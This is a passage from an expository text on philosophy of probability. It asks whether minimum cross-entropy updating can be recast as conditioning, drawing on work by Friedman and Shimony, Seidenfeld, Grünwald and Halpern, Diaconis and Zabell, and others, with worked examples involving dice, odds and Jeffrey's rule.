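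Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony used this kind of argument against Jaynes's principle in 1971. Take the earlier game that pays nothing, one pound or two pounds with equal probability, and suppose you are about to learn its expected payout. The rule makes the three probabilities proportional to 1, r and r², so the probability of winning one pound is

r / (1 + r + r²).

This is 1/3 when r is 1 and lower for every other value of r. r is 1 only if the reported payout is one pound, which is what you already expected. Every other report lowers the probability of winning one pound, so the average can be 1/3 only if those other reports together had a probability of zero. The rule therefore agrees with conditioning only if you were already certain that the reported payout would be one pound.

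The same is true for a reported average of any quantity f that takes at least three values. The rule multiplies the probability of x by exp(k f(x))/Z, and the average of this multiplier over all the messages must be 1 for every x. As a function of f, each multiplier with a nonzero k curves upwards, so their average does too and can equal 1 for at most two values of f. If f takes only two values, there is no conflict, because the constraint just sets new probabilities for two cells and the rule reduces to Jeffrey's.

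In 1986 Teddy Seidenfeld extended the objection to cover minimum cross-entropy updates on new odds between two mutually exclusive events, as in Judy's problem. Every message except 1 to 1 raises her probability of Blue above 1/2, so if the rule is conditioning on a larger set of possibilities, all those messages together must have had a probability of zero. The same problem arises with unequal priors, because announced odds that differ from the old ones always lower the probability of Red.

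A bookmaker could exploit this. Suppose Judy expects the officer to announce either 3 to 1 or 1 to 3, and plans to use the rule. Before the message, she thinks 50p is a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if she is in Blue territory, so she sells one. After either message, she thinks 53p is a fair price and buys the ticket back, losing 3p wherever she is.

### Jeffrey's rule and the friend's ear

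Jeffrey's rule can pass the test. Grünwald and Halpern assume that reports are accurate, meaning that a cell has probability 0.8 given a report that assigns it 0.8. Jeffrey's rule is then correct if and only if the report is equally likely in every state within a cell. The report's probability may differ between cells, which is how the report can carry information about them.

In the earlier example, the recording of Shakespeare dates from before 1950 with probability 0.6 if the reader is Olivier and 0.3 if it is Gielgud. A friend listens and reports a probability of either 0.8 or 0.2 that the reader is Olivier. If the recording's age does not affect how the friend judges the voice, a report of 0.8 should raise your probability of an early recording from 0.45 to 0.54, as Jeffrey's rule requires.

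Suppose instead that the friend always recognises the voice on later recordings, but on early ones says 0.8 two thirds of the time whoever is reading. The reports are still accurate about the reader. Olivier really is the reader 80% of the time when the friend says 0.8, and 20% of the time when the friend says 0.2. But the report now also carries information about the recording's age:

| | Early recording, after "0.8" | Early recording, after "0.2" | Average |
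|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey's rule | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Conditioning on the report | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

Both rows average to the prior, so Friedman and Shimony's argument doesn't rule out Jeffrey's rule. Whether the rule is right depends on the friend. For any set of reports about a single partition that give every cell a positive probability, Grünwald and Halpern show how to construct a prior under which Jeffrey's rule is right for all of them.

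### Two overlapping events

The rule is harder to recast as conditioning when a report gives new probabilities to two overlapping events, such as "works nights" and "drives" in the factory example. Grünwald and Halpern consider a person who will receive one of two possible reports, each giving a probability for both events. They prove that minimum cross-entropy updating can match conditioning for both reports only if each update reduces to Jeffrey's rule, meaning that updating on one of the two probabilities already gives the other its reported value.

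The proof uses the averaging law again. For each report, the rule multiplies every cell of the table by a common factor, then by u if the employee works nights and by v if the employee drives. Each cell's multiplier must average 1 over the two reports. For day-shift bus passengers the multiplier is just the common factor, so if you multiply the probability of each report by its common factor, you get two weights that add up to 1. The other three cells then require that, under these weights,

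- u averages 1,
- v averages 1,
- u × v averages 1.

So u and v must be uncorrelated. With only two reports, u and v are always correlated if both differ between the reports, so one of them must be the same in both. Since it averages 1, it must equal 1. The rule can then reweight only one partition.

Grünwald and Halpern conclude that updating on the smaller set of possibilities is likely to be highly misleading. The theorem doesn't justify so strong a conclusion for overlapping events, because the proof depends on having exactly two possible reports. With four, u and v can easily be uncorrelated.

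The timetable and the yawn are an example. Suppose that whether an employee yawns depends only on the shift, and what is in the bag depends only on the means of transport. A colleague sees both clues and tells you only the resulting totals, 0.588 for the night shift and 0.471 for driving. Minimum cross-entropy updating on those totals gives night-shift drivers a probability of 0.376, the same as conditioning on both clues. The two methods also agree if the colleague sees only one clue, or neither. They agree because conditioning on separate clues about rows and columns leaves the table's odds ratio at 6, and so does the rule.

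The rule can therefore pass the test outside Jeffrey's case if the news about the two events comes from unrelated sources. It cannot pass this way for the game's expected payout or for Judy's odds, because there the averaging argument applies to any number of messages.

### A theorem that seems to point the other way

Diaconis and Zabell proved (Theorem 2.1) that you can represent a change from P to Q as conditioning on an event in some larger space if and only if there is a number B such that Q(x) ≤ B × P(x) for every x. This result at first looks incompatible with the preceding discussion.

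We can construct the larger set of possibilities by adding an event E that has probability Q(x) / (B × P(x)) when the true state is x. The bound ensures that this is never more than 1. The probability of "x and E" is then Q(x)/B, so E has a total probability of 1/B, and conditioning on E gives exactly Q(x). The bound is also necessary, because "x and E" can't be more probable than x, so conditioning on E can't multiply the probability of x by more than 1/P(E).

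When there are finitely many states and the prior gives each a positive probability, conditioning on some event B always gives the required posterior. Judy's minimum cross-entropy posterior, for example, can be obtained by conditioning on an event that has probability 1 if she is in the Red Headquarters area, 1/3 if she is in the Red Second Company area, and 0.76 if she is in Blue. The event's overall probability is 0.713, and conditioning on it gives Blue a probability of 0.533.

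But Judy might have found that the event did not occur, which has a probability of 0.287. She would then be certain that she wasn't in the Red Headquarters area and would give Blue a probability of 0.42. Minimum cross-entropy updating could not produce this result from any announcement of odds within Red, because such announcements never lower the probability of Blue. If you use a different event, the probability of Blue must still fall when the event doesn't occur, to balance its rise when it does.

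Diaconis and Zabell's theorem concerns one change of belief at a time, and it lets you choose the event after you know the new probabilities. It can't justify an updating rule on a finite set, because even the absurd response to the die's reported average, which split all the probability between faces 4 and 5, comes from conditioning on some event. Friedman, Shimony and Seidenfeld asked for a single space that works for every message a person might have received.

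On an infinite set, the theorem excludes some updates, including some by minimum cross-entropy. Suppose you toss a fair coin until the first head, which takes two tosses on average, and then accept a report that the average is four. The rule changes the probability that the first head comes on toss n from (1/2)ⁿ to 1/4 × (3/4)ⁿ⁻¹. The ratio of the new probability to the old grows by half with each extra toss, without bound, so conditioning on an event of positive probability could not have produced the change.

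Philosophers now call the construction "superconditioning". *Superconditioning* (2024) applies it to learning experiences whose content a person can't express as a proposition. The propositions in the larger space are formal idealisations, and the person need not have any opinions about them. That makes the construction useful for studying changes of belief, but such a proposition can't be the person's reason for the change.

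### Declining the test

Williams rejected the idea that the posterior should be a conditional probability. On this view, the rule produces a new distribution that satisfies the constraint, and the averaging law applies only to conditional probabilities within one distribution.

Conditioning on a larger space removes any formal contradiction, and it suits the story of Judy quite well. But as Grünwald and Halpern admit, she would almost certainly not have thought of a larger space before she called, and she couldn't have known what form it should take until she heard the reply. Larger spaces can also be too big to use. If each of 100 people may or may not have a disease, there are already 2¹⁰⁰ possible states before you add any messages.

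But the bookmaker's trick works without a detailed larger space, as long as Judy expects uneven odds of some kind and knows that she will use the rule.

In *Objective bayesianism, bayesian conditionalisation and voluntarism*, Williamson accepts that the two methods differ and argues that the difference counts against conditioning. Objective Bayesians hold that evidence limits which beliefs are reasonable and that, on a finite set, a person should adopt the distribution of greatest entropy within those limits. Someone who does this afresh whenever the evidence changes need not make today's beliefs the average of tomorrow's. Williamson also argues that the dynamic Dutch book defence of conditioning fails. If that is right, Judy's loss of 3p doesn't show that she is irrational, although a bookmaker who knew how she updates could still exploit it.

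Gaifman and Vasudevan (2012), in *Deceptive updating and minimal information methods*, take the opposite view. They argue that in a wide range of cases, methods that minimise information conflict with the standard conception of rational degrees of belief. They define a class of "deceptive" updating methods and hold that a rationally coherent person can't use them.

Skyrms makes a more conciliatory proposal in *Updating, supposing, and maxent*. He distinguishes learning that something is true from supposing what the world would be like if it were, and thinks the two call for different rules. On this view, minimum cross-entropy is a bad rule for learning but a reasonable one for supposing.

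The larger-space test doesn't apply to a supposition. If you suppose that a die averages 4.5, no one has sent you a message, so you can't ask how likely the message was or why the sender chose it. There is also no reason for the results of supposing 4.5, supposing 2.5 and so on to average to what you actually believe. This explains how the rule can be attractive in the abstract and still mislead someone who receives a message by radio. But it doesn't fully explain Judy's case, because many people would say that Blue should stay at 1/2 even if Judy merely supposed that the odds within Red were 3 to 1.

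### Averages of many trials

The rule nearly matches conditioning for one important kind of evidence. Suppose someone throws a fair die n times and tells you that the results averaged 4.5. The larger space contains every possible sequence of n results, and the report is an ordinary event in it, so you can condition on that event to find the probabilities for the first throw.

With two throws, the total must be 9. The possible sequences are 3 and 6, 4 and 5, 5 and 4, and 6 and 3, so the first throw is equally likely to have been any face from 3 to 6. Counting sequences in the same way for more throws gives:

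| Face on the first throw | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 throws | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 4 throws | 0.038 | 0.075 | 0.125 | 0.188 | 0.263 | 0.313 |
| 10 throws | 0.047 | 0.077 | 0.119 | 0.176 | 0.247 | 0.334 |
| Minimum cross-entropy | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |

As the number of throws grows, the probabilities approach the minimum cross-entropy posterior. Jan van Campenhout and Thomas Cover published a result of this kind in 1981, and probabilists call the general version the Gibbs conditioning principle.

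It works because relative entropy measures how improbable a set of frequencies is. The probability that n independent throws show frequencies Q is roughly exp(−n D(Q||P)), apart from factors that matter much less when n is large. So among frequencies with an average of 4.5, those with the smallest relative entropy from the prior are overwhelmingly the most likely. In 100 throws, getting 50 fours and 50 fives is less likely than getting frequencies close to the minimum cross-entropy posterior by a factor of more than 10³⁰. Caticha regards this link as a strength of entropic methods, because they can both select a distribution and show how much less probable the rejected ones are.

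The result is consistent with the averaging argument, which requires reports of anything unexpected to have probability zero. For a fair die, the probability of such reports is very close to zero when n is large. For example, the chance that 100 throws average 4.5 or more is less than one in 50 million.

The result also concerns a throw that is already part of the reported average, not the next one. If you are certain that the die is fair and that its throws are independent, you should still give each face a probability of 1/6 on the next throw, even after 100 throws with an average of 4.5. To learn about the next throw from earlier ones, you have to start out unsure how the die is loaded, and what you learn depends on the probabilities you first gave to the possible loadings.

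In the game with three payouts, suppose you consider every combination of long-run frequencies equally likely, and then learn that the long-run average payout is £1.50. The frequency of the £2 payout must lie between 0.5 and 0.75, and every value in that range is equally likely, so on average it is 0.625. The next game therefore pays nothing, £1 or £2 with probabilities 0.125, 0.250 and 0.625. Minimum cross-entropy updating instead gives 0.116, 0.268 and 0.616.

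The figures are close, but no prior over the frequencies could make them match for every average you might learn. Seidenfeld proved a similar result for Jaynes's own version of the die problem. He showed that no prior that treats the order of the throws as irrelevant yields the maximum entropy predictions for the next throw.
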